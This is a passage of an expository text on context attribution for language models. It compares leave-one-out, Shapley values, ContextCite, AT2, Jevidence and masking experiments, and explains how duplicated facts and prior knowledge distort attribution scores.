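*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses self-repair as a search method, removing the main components behind an answer and then testing which of the others have become important. An auditor can likewise block the strongest link and check whether any of the others now matters. If the model still gives the answer when every later position is blocked from reading any of the documents, it didn't need them to answer. But it may still have read the answer in a document during the original run, even if it could also have supplied it from memory.

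## Experiments that remove context items

Attention knockout leaves an item in the text, so its information may still reach the answer through later tokens. Deleting the item prevents its information from reaching the answer by any path. The experimenter doesn't have to choose heads or layers, and only needs the probability of the original answer with and without the item. However, the effect of a deletion depends on what else is in the context, and 100 sentences have about 10³⁰ possible subsets, which is too many to test.

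### Leave-one-out and its cost

Leave-one-out deletes one item at a time. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) scores each item by how much the log-probability of the answer drops when the item is deleted, the same measure SelfCite uses for citations. If deleting a sentence lowers the probability of the answer from 0.8 to 0.2, the sentence scores ln 4, or 1.39. In each run, the experimenter supplies the original answer and measures its probability, so the model doesn't write a new one. A context with $n$ items needs $n + 1$ runs, which can take far more computation than writing the answer did.

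AttriBoT reduces this computation in several ways. The keys and values of the text before a deleted item don't change, so the experimenter can store and reuse them, which saves about half the computation without altering the scores. The other methods approximate the scores. One deletes whole paragraphs first, then tests single sentences only in the paragraphs that matter most. For ten paragraphs of ten sentences, keeping the top two means 30 deletions instead of 100. The 20 single-sentence deletions use only those two paragraphs as context, so the model processes only about 13 per cent as much text overall.

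Using a small model from the same family in place of a large one can also reduce computation. On HotpotQA, scores from Llama models with one to eight billion parameters correlated strongly with those of the 70-billion-parameter model. When a small model was used only to discard the less important half of the context, it kept 90 per cent of the sources that were important for the large model's output. Liu and colleagues combined several shortcuts to make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster. However, a small model may identify the wrong sentence as the source of a mistake that only the large model makes. It is therefore safer to use the small model for discarding text and repeat the final deletions on the large one.

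The paragraph shortcut works only if the effect of deleting a paragraph is close to the sum of the effects of deleting each of its sentences separately. On HotpotQA, the correlation between the two was 0.97. It would probably be lower for paragraphs that repeat information, as the context in the Tuesday example does.

The choice of unit can also change which evidence an auditor finds. In *TokenShapley*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a response recommending a medicine, in which one part concerns migraine frequency and another concerns liver toxicity. A single top-ranked sentence may cover the benefit and omit the risk, so they attribute each important word in the response to individual tokens in the context. Smaller units give more detail, but leave-one-out then needs many more runs, and a reader or a model can often infer a single missing word from the rest of its sentence.

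### Shapley values

Leave-one-out measures what an item adds when everything else is present. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages what item $s_i$ adds to every possible combination of the other items in the context $C$:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus s_i} \frac{v(S \cup s_i) - v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

Here $v(S)$ is the quantity of interest, such as the log-odds of the answer, when only the items in $S$ are present. The binomial coefficient counts the combinations of each size. The formula therefore averages the gain from adding the item over combinations of the same size, then averages the results over all sizes.

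The Tuesday head is small enough to calculate in full. Suppose the start token and the room number always stay, and the other three items may be present or absent.

| Items present | Head's output |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 0 |
| Monday note | −0.16 |
| One copy | 0.59 |
| One copy and the Monday note | 0.41 |
| Both copies | 1.02 |
| Both copies and the Monday note | 0.84 |

Copy A adds 0.59 when it is the first of the three items placed in the context. It adds 0.44 if only copy B is already there and 0.57 if only the Monday note is, an average of 0.50. If both are already there, it adds 0.43. Copy A's Shapley value is the average of 0.59, 0.50 and 0.43, which is 0.51. Copy B's is also 0.51, and the Monday note's is −0.17. The three values always add up to the difference between the full output and the output without any of the items, which is 0.84 here. The leave-one-out effects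 of 0.43, 0.43 and −0.18 add up to only 0.68.

The exact calculation needs one run for every subset of the items, which means eight runs here and about 3 × 10²⁹ for 98 sentences. TokenShapley avoids this by calculating exact Shapley values for a simpler predictor instead of the language model. It stores each context token with a vector representing the text before it. To explain a word in the response, it finds the context tokens whose preceding text is most similar and predicts the next word by a vote among them. The computation for this kind of predictor grows only with the square of the number of tokens.

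Xiao and colleagues report that this improved the accuracy of token-level attribution by 11 to 23 per cent over earlier methods. However, the values describe the vote, and the method removes nothing from the language model's own context. A context token can get a positive score only if it matches the response token. The method is therefore good at finding matching text, but it can't credit a sentence that the model used to work out an answer worded differently.

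### How ContextCite estimates removal effects

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates the effects of all the items from a small number of random deletions:

1. Divide the context into items, usually sentences.
2. Keep each item with a probability of one half, and delete the rest.
3. Run the model on the remaining text and record the probability $p$ of the original answer.
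4. Convert this probability to log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, typically 32 to 256 times.
6. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the items present:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if item $i$ was present and 0 if it was not. The coefficient $w_i$ is the item's score. The method uses log-odds because they can take any value, while a sum of effects could easily push a probability above 1 or below 0.

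With 98 sentences and 32 runs, there are more unknown coefficients than measurements, so ordinary least squares can't determine them. ContextCite uses the lasso, a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the coefficients and sets most of the small ones to zero. This makes sense if only a few sentences matter. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted single sentences from news articles and encyclopedia pages, usually only a few of the deletions changed the probability of a given statement by a factor of two or more.

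For the Tuesday head, suppose we use the head's output in place of the log-odds and include each of the eight combinations once. The coefficient of copy A is then the unweighted average of its four gains.

| Item | Attention weight | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Copy B | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Monday note | 0.06 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

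A lasso penalty of 0.01 in the standard software would move each coefficient in the last column 0.04 closer to zero. The fitted model predicts 0.88 for the full context, close to the true output of 0.84. The three removal methods nearly agree because the items' effects in this head are almost additive. The methods can differ sharply when any one of several items is enough to produce the answer.

In one example from the 2024 paper, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite used 32 random deletions, while leave-one-out would need 98. Two sentences accounted for most of the result. The log-odds fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two sentences were present. Deleting both changed the log-odds by about the sum of the changes from deleting each one alone.

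ContextCite also measures a slightly different effect from leave-one-out. Each of its runs omits about half the sentences, so a coefficient describes what a sentence adds to a typical half-empty context, whereas leave-one-out measures what it adds to the context the model actually had. An auditor who wants to know whether deleting one document would have changed a particular answer should check by deleting that document alone.

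### Top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score

Researchers usually compare attribution methods with two metrics, both based on deleting context items. The top-k drop is how much the answer's log-probability falls when the experimenter deletes the $k$ items that a method ranks highest. A larger drop means that the method found more influential items. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the method's scores for all items together. The experimenter draws random subsets of the context and, for each one, adds up the method's scores for the items present. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the answer's actual probabilities given each subset. A value of 1 means that the sums and the probabilities rank the subsets in the same order.

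The Tuesday head shows why both measures are useful. Attention weights, leave-one-out, Shapley values and the linear fit all rank the two copies above the Monday note, so they get the same top-1 drop (0.43) and top-2 drop (1.00). But attention weights can't be negative, so including the Monday note raises their sum even though the note lowers the output. Over the eight combinations, attention weights have an LDS of 0.76, while the other three methods reach 1.

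Cohen-Wang and colleagues used both scores on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about Wikipedia articles, HotpotQA, and news articles to summarise. With only 32 deletions per answer, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, averaged attention and a measure of similarity in meaning. Averaged attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. Validating attention maps on Llama-3-8B would therefore not have justified trusting them on Phi-3-mini.

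These comparisons are partly circular. No method can beat leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, because leave-one-out ranks items by exactly that quantity. ContextCite fits its coefficients to random deletions of the kind that the LDS uses, whereas attention weights and gradients are not fitted to deletions. The usual defence is that the test uses new random subsets, so a method can't succeed by memorising the old ones, and that if influence means the effect of removal, a good method ought to predict removals. This seems right, and a high LDS is good evidence that a method predicts the effects of deletions. It is weaker evidence about other changes, such as correcting a number in a sentence.

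### Does deletion make the text too strange?

Deletion can leave a pronoun without its noun or an answer without its question. Such text may not appear in the model's training data, and the model may assign the original answer a lower probability because the text is broken, even if the answer didn't come from the deleted words. The problem is probably worst when an experimenter deletes single words or half of a closely argued passage.

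*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) compares a token with its possible replacements instead of deleting it. If the token is "Tuesday", the method calculates the probability of the response with each token that could stand in its place. It then averages these probabilities, weighting each by the model's estimate of how likely that token is given the rest of the prompt. To get the score, it divides the response's probability with the real token by this average and takes the logarithm. Implausible replacements get almost no weight, so strange text hardly affects the result.

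The average requires much more calculation than a deletion, since a vocabulary may contain more than 100,000 tokens. It also makes the score measure the information that a token adds to the rest of the prompt. If another sentence in the prompt gives the day as Tuesday, the model can predict the hidden word with near certainty, and the score will be close to zero. Shilpika and colleagues say their work concerns the statistics of text and doesn't attempt to describe how a model reaches a decision.

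In one attempt at gentler scoring, the experimenter keeps each word's vector with a probability equal to the word's attribution score, and otherwise replaces it with zeros. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this approach. A method whose scores average 0.8 keeps 80 per cent of the words, while one averaging 0.2 keeps 20 per cent. The first method therefore has an advantage in a test of whether the kept words are enough to reproduce the output, even if it ranks the words less well.

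They correct this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen to give a set average. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 average 0.5. Raised to the power 2.75, they become 0.75, 0.15 and 0.002, which average 0.3. The ranking stays the same, and every method keeps the same expected number of words. After this correction, no method consistently did best on Llama and Mistral models when the test was whether the highest-scoring words were sufficient. A method of their own, which combines gradients with attention, did well when the test was how much the output changed without those words.

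Huang and Chan also propose running each test twice, once with attention recomputed for the altered text and once with the attention weights held at their original values. Only the first version includes the model's adjustment to the missing words, so the second comes closer to measuring what those words contributed in the original run. Neither version fully resolves the objection, because a sentence with some of its vectors set to zero is also unlike anything in training.

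### Attention, rollout and gradients on a current model

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, compared raw attention with rollout, gradients and newer methods on Llama-3.1-8B. They zeroed the vectors of the highest-ranked tokens and recorded how much of the correct next token's probability remained, which they call disruption. They then zeroed the vectors of all the other tokens instead, and called the remaining probability recovery. A good method has low disruption and high recovery. The table gives recovery minus disruption, each measured over a range of token counts.

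| Method | Recalling facts | Questions about a paragraph | Sentiment of film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Attention, averaged | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Plain gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
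| Random order | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Layer-wise target propagation, the paper's own method, starts from the vector that raises the score of the chosen output token. It carries this vector backwards through the network, using linear approximations of the attention and feed-forward parts, to estimate how much each input token pushes the output in that direction. DePass splits up the forward calculation instead, and took about 40 times as long as layer-wise target propagation on the paragraph questions. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path from an empty input to the real one, which makes them less noisy than a single gradient.

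Averaged attention did surprisingly well on questions about a paragraph, where the answer usually depends on a short span of text. It finished within three points of the best method, and it also did well on Llama-3-8B in the ContextCite tests. It was helped by the fact that the experimenters ranked only tokens within the paragraph, so an attention sink at the start of the prompt couldn't come first. Rollout did much worse than the averages it is built from, possibly because it tends to favour early tokens in models that generate text.

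All the existing methods performed poorly on film reviews. The evidence for a positive or negative verdict is spread over many words, so removing several of them has little effect. Removing the top tokens ranked by even the best method left 69 per cent of the original probability on average, compared with 84 per cent when tokens were removed in random order.

Setting vectors to zero raises the same worry about unusual inputs, so Jantsch and colleagues compared their method with activation patching, which replaces part of a calculation with the corresponding part from another run. The replacement is then at least something the model produces. For 1,024 attention heads on a task about names, the two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.80. The rank correlation was only 0.39, but about 900 of the heads had almost no effect, so their order means little. The agreement for heads is reassuring,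 but the researchers did not repeat this check for the input tokens in the table.

### AT2 learns which heads to read

Averaging treats all heads alike, although only a few are retrieval heads that copy text into the answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead give each head its own coefficient. Their method, AT2, adds up the attention that head $h$ gives to the tokens of item $i$, averages it over the tokens of the answer to get $A_{h,i}$, and calculates

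$$\text{score}_i = \sum_h \theta_h\, A_{h,i}$$

Suppose that one head gives 0.6 of its weight to item A and 0.1 to item B, while another gives 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B. Averaging the two heads ranks B first, with 0.45 to A's 0.35. If removal experiments on other texts have shown that the first head's weights predict influence well and the second's do not, the heads' weights might be multiplied by coefficients of 1 and 0.1 before being added. Item A then scores 0.61 and item B 0.18.

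AT2 learns the coefficients from 2,000 examples, each with 32 random deletions. The coefficients start out equal, which is the same as averaging, and training adjusts them to maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the remaining items and the log-odds of the answer. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, as many as ContextCite would need for 2,000 answers at 32 deletions each. After training, AT2 needs no deletions, and scoring an answer takes less than half the time of one run of the model, even when the software has to recompute the attention weights.

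The tests used 400 examples from each of four datasets of questions and news summaries, with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and gradients on both the top-5 drop and the LDS. It performed about as well as ContextCite's procedure, which was run with 32, 64, 128 and 256 deletions per answer, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did badly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients learned by deleting tokens also worked for whole sentences. A separate test used AT2 to find which parts of a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's written reasoning influenced its final answer, and the results were similar.

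Attention therefore carries information about influence, provided one knows which heads to use. Many attention patterns can in principle produce the same output, but these models evidently use their heads consistently enough that one fixed set of coefficients works on new texts. Averaged attention failed on Phi-3.5-mini because it mixed the useful heads with the rest.

This is a weaker claim than that the attention weights explain the answer. The information about influence comes from the deletions, and the attention weights are a way to predict the effects of deletions with less computation. A head could have a high coefficient because it tends to attend to influential text, even if other heads carry that text to the answer. An auditor also cannot guess the coefficients from the design of the model. The largest ones were concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread across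 the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, so each model needs its own removal experiments.

### Jevidence and the evidence that people marked

In November 2026, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues reported in *Jevidence* that a method they had trained to predict leave-one-out effects beat leave-one-out itself. This was possible because they judged both methods by a standard other than influence.

Jevidence works with System One models, classifiers built from language models that choose among fixed options without writing any text first. For each of 44,747 training questions, the researchers measured how much the probability of the chosen option fell when they deleted each passage. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts these drops from attention weights, with a separate coefficient for each head, as in AT2. Unlike AT2, Jevidence reads attention from the last few positions of the prompt as well as from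 the very last one, where the model makes its decision.

The test had 3,279 questions from seven datasets, including contracts, financial reports and clinical trials. People had marked the passages that support each correct answer. The typical document had 36 passages. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each method ranked a marked passage first. The two Jeff models are System One models, and the other two are general language models that choose an option when prompted.

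| Method | Extra runs per question | Jeff-1.1-Large | Gemma-4-31B | Jeff-1.1-Qwen-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jevidence | 0 | 90.3 | 88.9 | 85.1 | 77.9 |
| ContextCite | 128 | 86.4 | 79.2 | 87.1 | 81.2 |
| LIME | 32 | 78.9 | 66.2 | 79.4 | 71.6 |
| Leave-one-out | one per passage | 78.4 | 62.9 | 80.4 | 73.2 |
| Kernel SHAP | 33 | 62.6 | 54.4 | 62.2 | 54.0 |
| AT2 | 0 | 54.9 | 41.5 | 67.3 | 45.3 |
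| Word matching | 0 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| Attention from the last position | 0 | 15.6 | 16.6 | 23.5 | 16.2 |
| Random order | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

(LIME is an older relative of ContextCite that gives more weight to deletions that leave most of the text in place. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values from a weighted linear fit.)

Jevidence adds 2 to 7 per cent to the time of a decision, while ContextCite takes 68 to 88 times as long. Jevidence beat leave-one-out on 20 of the 24 models that Cheng and colleagues tried, but ContextCite was better than Jevidence on the two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Jevidence can also be sensitive to its settings. On financial questions with Jeff-1.1-Qwen-27B, it succeeded 69.3 per cent of the time when it read eight positions before the last one, and 93.5 per cent when it read seven.

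Where the method reads attention mattered more than how it learns the coefficients. Cheng and colleagues started from AT2 and made one change at a time, averaging the results over eight models. AT2 found a marked passage in 46.8 per cent of cases. Ignoring layers that attend only to nearby text raised this to 56.0 per cent, and training on single deletions instead of random ones raised it to 63.1. Reading attention from the positions just before the last one, instead of from the last one, raised it to 83.5. A plain sum of the attention from the last four positions, without any training, found a marked passage in 76 to 87 per cent of cases on the Gemma-based models, but in only 13 to 45 per cent on the Qwen-based models.

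People marked these passages because they support the correct answer, without knowing how any model would use them. The test therefore measures support, and Cheng and colleagues say they are interested in evidence relevant to the question. Leave-one-out can do badly on this test even when it correctly measures a passage's influence on the model. On questions where deleting a single marked passage lowered the probability of the chosen option by at least 0.05, Jevidence was only 1.2 percentage points ahead of leave-one-out on Jeff-1.1-Large and 4.6 points ahead on Gemma-4-31B. On the other questions, it led by 20 to 30 points on Jeff-1.1-Large and 34 to 42 on Gemma-4-31B. These included questions where the document repeated the evidence and questions the model could answer without the document. If a model doesn't need the document, a leave-one-out effect close to zero is accurate.

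Jevidence probably does better on such questions because it uses the same coefficients everywhere. They are fitted to identify heads that tend to attend to influential passages when influence is easy to measure, and those heads still attend to relevant passages when the model has another copy or can answer without them. Attention is therefore a useful guide to which text is relevant, but it doesn't show that the text changed the decision.

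In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues took 550 questions about financial reports and asked the models whether a proposed figure was correct. The proposal was either the right figure, a wrong one or the letter x. Jevidence found the marked passages about equally often in all three versions, but leave-one-out did much worse with the wrong figure or the letter, in some models by 60 per cent or more. A model can reject "x" as a financial figure without looking at the report, so deleting the relevant row would be expected to have little effect.

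Jevidence also finds the marked evidence when the model is wrong. With Gemma-4-12B, a marked passage ranked first for 89.9 per cent of the questions the model answered correctly and 85.1 per cent of those it answered incorrectly. This helps someone correct the answer by leading them to the passage the model should have relied on. Someone who wants to know why the model made the mistake may need a different passage, such as one giving a figure for the wrong year, and would have to delete that passage to see whether the answer changes.

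## Tests in which the true source is known

Deletion tests favour attribution methods that are built on deletions, and tests against passages that people marked measure whether a passage supports the answer rather than whether it influenced the model. An experimenter can avoid both problems by arranging the context so that only one item can supply the answer, for example by inventing a fact, stating it once in a long document, and checking that the model can't answer without that sentence. If the model answers correctly when the sentence is present, the information must have come from there. Some attention head must have taken information from the sentence, the answer depends on it, and the sentence supports the answer. The model has therefore used the sentence in every sense of "use", and a method that ranks another sentence first is wrong.

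That agreement is also the weakness of the test. In ordinary documents the senses no longer agree, because reports repeat their main figures and models have already learned many of the facts in them. A method can find every planted sentence and still mislead an auditor about a fact that appears twice. Some newer tests therefore also plant or control these complications.

### Masking one copy of a fact

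Long documents often state a fact in several places. One report on American voters says that 92 per cent saw more mudslinging than in past elections, and gives the figure in a chart and a sentence on one page and again in a chart and a sentence 27 pages later. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, looked for such copies in a benchmark of long PDFs that marks one source for each answer. They found a copy outside the marked source for 19.5 per cent of 154 questions, and for more than half of those about financial reports. Claude, an AI model, labelled the copies. Two people who rechecked a small sample found that it had missed some, so the true share may be nearer 30 per cent.

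For their masking experiment, they selected 157 facts, of which 59 had copies and 98 seemed to appear in only one place. Nearly all the inputs had six pages, including the page with the marked source, any page with a copy, and some distractors. They covered the relevant lines with grey boxes and asked the question again. The table shows the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct.

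| Model | Fact with copies, marked source masked | Fact with copies, all copies masked | Fact without copies, source masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 31% | 16% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 31% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 53% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76% | 20% | 11% |

Of the correct answers about facts with copies, 41 to 56 per cent stayed correct when the marked source was masked but became wrong when every copy was masked. These shares come from only 25 to 32 facts per model, but masking random lines of the same total area changed far fewer answers (4 to 10 per cent). With Qwen3-4B, masking only the other copies also left 76 per cent of the answers correct. Real documents therefore contain cases much like the two Tuesday sentences, in which the answer needs at least one copy but no particular one.

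The last column of the table shows that a single source is hard to guarantee. Yuan and colleagues had decided in advance that, for facts without copies, masking the source should leave at most 20 per cent of answers correct, excluding questions the model could answer with no document. Two models failed this check, InternVL3-8B narrowly (20.4 per cent) and GPT-6.1 Sol clearly (28.4 per cent). In most cases where the answer stayed correct, the fact was still somewhere in the input, for example in a picture that the search for matching text had missed. These leaks don't explain the main result, because an answer that stays correct under both masks narrows the gap between them.

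Yuan and colleagues separate three questions that are easy to confuse in a masking test. Masking one region tests whether the answer needs that region, and masking every copy of the fact tests whether the answer depends on the fact being in the document. Neither test answers the third question, which is which copy the model read.

An auditor seldom has a list of the copies to mask. The researchers therefore had a model write out the fact as a sentence, search the document for similar text, and check whether each candidate stated the same fact. This found only about half of the pages with copies. Masking what it found in the six-page inputs still lowered the share of surviving answers to between 32 and 38 per cent, which was 78 per cent of the reduction achieved by masking every known copy in the same way. Simply masking every block of text that contained the key number or phrase removed the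 answer more reliably. But it masked three times the area, and only about a quarter of the extra blocks were real copies, since a number like "41%" can refer to many different things.

Filtering can also remove questions with copies from a benchmark before anyone uses it. DocAttriBench, another 2026 benchmark, identifies the true source by masking one element of a page at a time, and it filters out ambiguous cases. Among 145 questions that Yuan and colleagues had labelled, it kept 68 per cent of those without copies and 37 per cent of those with them. They had no access to the filtering records, so this is only an association, but one would expect such a filter to have this effect. The remaining questions are an easier test of a method than real documents would be.

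### How credit splits, disappears or grows

Attribution methods differ widely in how they treat copies of a sentence, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose the first copy in the context raises the log-odds of an answer by 4, and further copies add nothing. Suppose also that an attention head gives the sentence 20 per cent of its weight when there is only one copy, and that every copy gets the same attention score.

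| Score | Only copy | Each of two copies | Each of five copies | Total for five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear fit to random deletions | 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Shapley value | 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Effect of the copy on its own | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Attention weight | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.56 |

When the source appears more than once, leave-one-out gives no credit to any copy. Shapley values split the credit evenly among the copies and preserve the total. A linear fit, which ContextCite uses, also splits the credit evenly between two copies, but the total shrinks when there are more. A copy makes a difference only when all the others have been deleted, and with five copies and random deletions that keep each item half the time, this happens in one case out of 16. The lasso would shrink such small coefficients further. Testing each copy on its own gives every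 copy full credit, so the total grows with the number of copies. The total attention weight on the copies also grows, although each copy gets less.

When Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on Qwen3-4B, the results were close to this calculation. The block of text containing the source scored 32.8 on average when the fact appeared once and 10.1 when it had copies. All the copies together scored 30.6, so most of the credit had been split among them. But the marked source fell from an average rank of 2.7 to 13.0, so an auditor who read only the top few lines could easily miss it. Rankings from 64 and 128 deletions agreed only moderately, so these averages are more reliable than any single ranking.

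*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* proposes a score called RISE that is meant to ignore repetition. It measures how much information an item gives about the output once the rest of the context is known. The paper proves that two exact duplicates both score zero, because each adds nothing to the other. RISE therefore misses a fact stated twice, as leave-one-out does. This conflicts with the paper's own example, in which two of three people giving directions to a café say to turn left. The paper argues that the first of the two should get the credit and the second almost none.

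The experiments used GPT-2 on questions about short passages. In 30 tests with overlapping passages, attention scored 0.84 and leave-one-out scored 0.01 on an index of how much credit was split across the overlap, where lower is meant to be better. This is good evidence that attention spreads credit over repeated text, but it doesn't show that leave-one-out handles repetition well, since a method that gives both passages almost no credit may have little to split. RISE had identical results to leave-one-out in these tests. In another test, with duplicated and reworded text, attention had the lowest splitting score (0.29), followed by RISE (0.50) and leave-one-out (0.73), although the paper's text describes RISE as the best at suppressing redundancy.

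The paper also argues that deletion methods give too much credit to the question. In one prompt, deletion assigned 92 per cent of the credit to the question and at most 8 per cent to any passage. That result seems correct for a different purpose, because the answer does depend on the question. An auditor interested in documents can keep the question in place and compare only the passages. A simplified version of RISE gave the question almost no credit, which is hard to reconcile with the formula, since no other part of the prompt contains the question.

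### Unique, interchangeable and jointly required tokens

An item can score zero because another item duplicates it, or score high because it works only together with another item. To test whether attribution methods can distinguish these cases, Brom and Weigang (2026, *Confidence Is Not a Promise*) planted invented tokens in the training data of Laya, a small System One model that sorts short Portuguese requests by intent. One token always indicated one intent. Either of two other tokens indicated a second intent, and two more indicated a third only when they appeared together. The model learned all three rules in each of three training runs.

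They divided each request into at most eight parts and ran the model on every combination, up to 256 runs per request. This makes it possible to calculate interactions as well as single scores. If $v(S)$ is the model's score for the answer when only the items in $S$ are present, the interaction between items A and B is

$$I_{AB}(S) = v(S \cup \{A,B\}) - v(S \cup \{A\}) - v(S \cup \{B\}) + v(S)$$

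This is what the two items add together, minus what each adds alone. The Shapley interaction index averages it over combinations of the other items, much as the Shapley value averages the gains from a single item. Suppose that $v$ is 1 if the model gives the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and that only A and B matter.

| Evidence | Leave-one-out (A, B) | Each alone (A, B) | Shapley value (A, B) | Interaction |
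|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone decides | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1 |
| Both are required | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |

The last two rows have identical Shapley values, although deleting a single item has no effect in one and eliminates the answer in the other. The sign of the interaction distinguishes the two rows. Comparing each item's leave-one-out effect with its effect alone also distinguishes them and takes fewer runs.

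Brom and Weigang scored five methods on the interchangeable tokens. Each method had to label the evidence as unique, interchangeable, jointly required or none of these. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.901 |
| HEDGE | 0.889 |
| Leave-one-out compared with the effect alone | 0.773 |
| Interaction with no other words present | 0.632 |
| Bayesian model | 0.300 |

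HEDGE is a 2020 method that looks for interactions while breaking a text into smaller and smaller phrases. The researchers proposed the Bayesian model themselves, and it failed the test they had set for it in advance. They suspect that rounding caused the failure. Except for the fourth row, the methods used probabilities rounded to two decimals, because a commercial model the researchers also studied returns nothing more precise. When the rounded probability is 1.00 both with and without a word, the data put no limit on how much the word added. The index did much better than the interaction calculated with no other words present, even though the latter used unrounded probabilities, so averaging over many combinations evidently helped.

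The test covers only interchangeable tokens, because the other two planted rules did not describe what the model had learned. The expected pattern of interactions appeared in every request with interchangeable tokens, but in only 35 to 38 per cent of those with a unique token and 3 to 6 per cent of those with a jointly required pair. Either token of that pair multiplied the odds of the intent by about 11 on its own, though the two together had a far larger effect. The planted rule was true of the training data, and the model's answers followed it, but the model's internal calculation did not match it. This is a general risk of planting a rule in training. A fact planted in the context is easier to control, because the experimenter can delete it and check whether the model still gives the same answer.

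The computation needed for interaction indices also grows quickly with the number of items. A context of 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs, and three or more copies of a fact may require testing larger groups. An auditor can reduce the work by first searching for passages with the same content and calculating interactions only among those.

### When the model already knows the fact

Knowledge stored in a model's weights works like a copy that the experimenter can't delete. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a passage stating that the function `df.append()` works in version 1 of the pandas programming library. The passage supports the model's answer, but if the model learned the same thing in training, deleting the passage changes little, and the passage's attribution score may be close to zero.

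To control what the models had learned, Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and two Qwen3 models on one collection of cybersecurity texts and held back another. For each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, they built a context containing three relevant passages from each collection. When the questions were asked without any context, fine-tuning raised the Llama model's accuracy from 42.2 to 76.6 per cent and the smaller Qwen model's from 53.8 to 96.8 per cent.

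They first checked each attribution method on the original models, before fine-tuning. Let $a_{\text{full}}$ be the accuracy with the full context, $a_{\text{none}}$ the accuracy with no context, $a_{\text{top}}$ the accuracy with only the highest-ranked passages, and $a_{\text{rest}}$ the accuracy with everything except those passages. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{a_{\text{top}} - a_{\text{none}}}{a_{\text{full}} - a_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{a_{\text{full}} - a_{\text{rest}}}{a_{\text{full}} - a_{\text{none}}}$$

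Suppose accuracy is 50 per cent without context and 70 per cent with all six passages. If accuracy is 62 per cent with the top passage alone and 66 per cent with the other five together, the top passage has a sufficiency of 0.6 and a necessity of 0.2. The table gives both measures for the highest-ranked passage, with sufficiency first.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
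| ContextCite | 0.38, 0.38 | 0.53, 0.21 | 0.57, 0.07 |
| TokenShapley | 0.46, 0.06 | 0.49, 0.19 | 0.62, 0.05 |
| AttriBoT | 0.25, 0.38 | 0.51, 0.33 | 0.56, 0.07 |
| TracLLM | 0.50, 0.75 | 0.86, 0.44 | 0.86, 0.25 |

TracLLM, a 2025 method, repeatedly divides the context in half and keeps the most promising parts. It scores each part both by deleting it and by testing it alone, which may be why its top passage did best on both measures. With the Qwen models, every method's top passage was more sufficient than necessary, by a very wide margin in the larger model. The other passages could evidently supply much of the same information, so these contexts were partly redundant even before fine-tuning. The Llama figures are less reliable. Most are multiples of one eighth, which suggests that the context improved accuracy only slightly and that a few questions could change the ratios a lot.

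The researchers then compared each method's ranking of the six passages before and after fine-tuning, using a measure that gives most weight to the top places. Agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. Two random orders of six passages would average about 0.33, so the lowest agreement was close to chance. The model's new knowledge probably caused the changes, but fine-tuning a model on unrelated text would show how much the rankings change without that knowledge. The attribution scores also fell for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which measure changes in the answer's probability, but barely changed for TokenShapley, which compares vectors inside the model.

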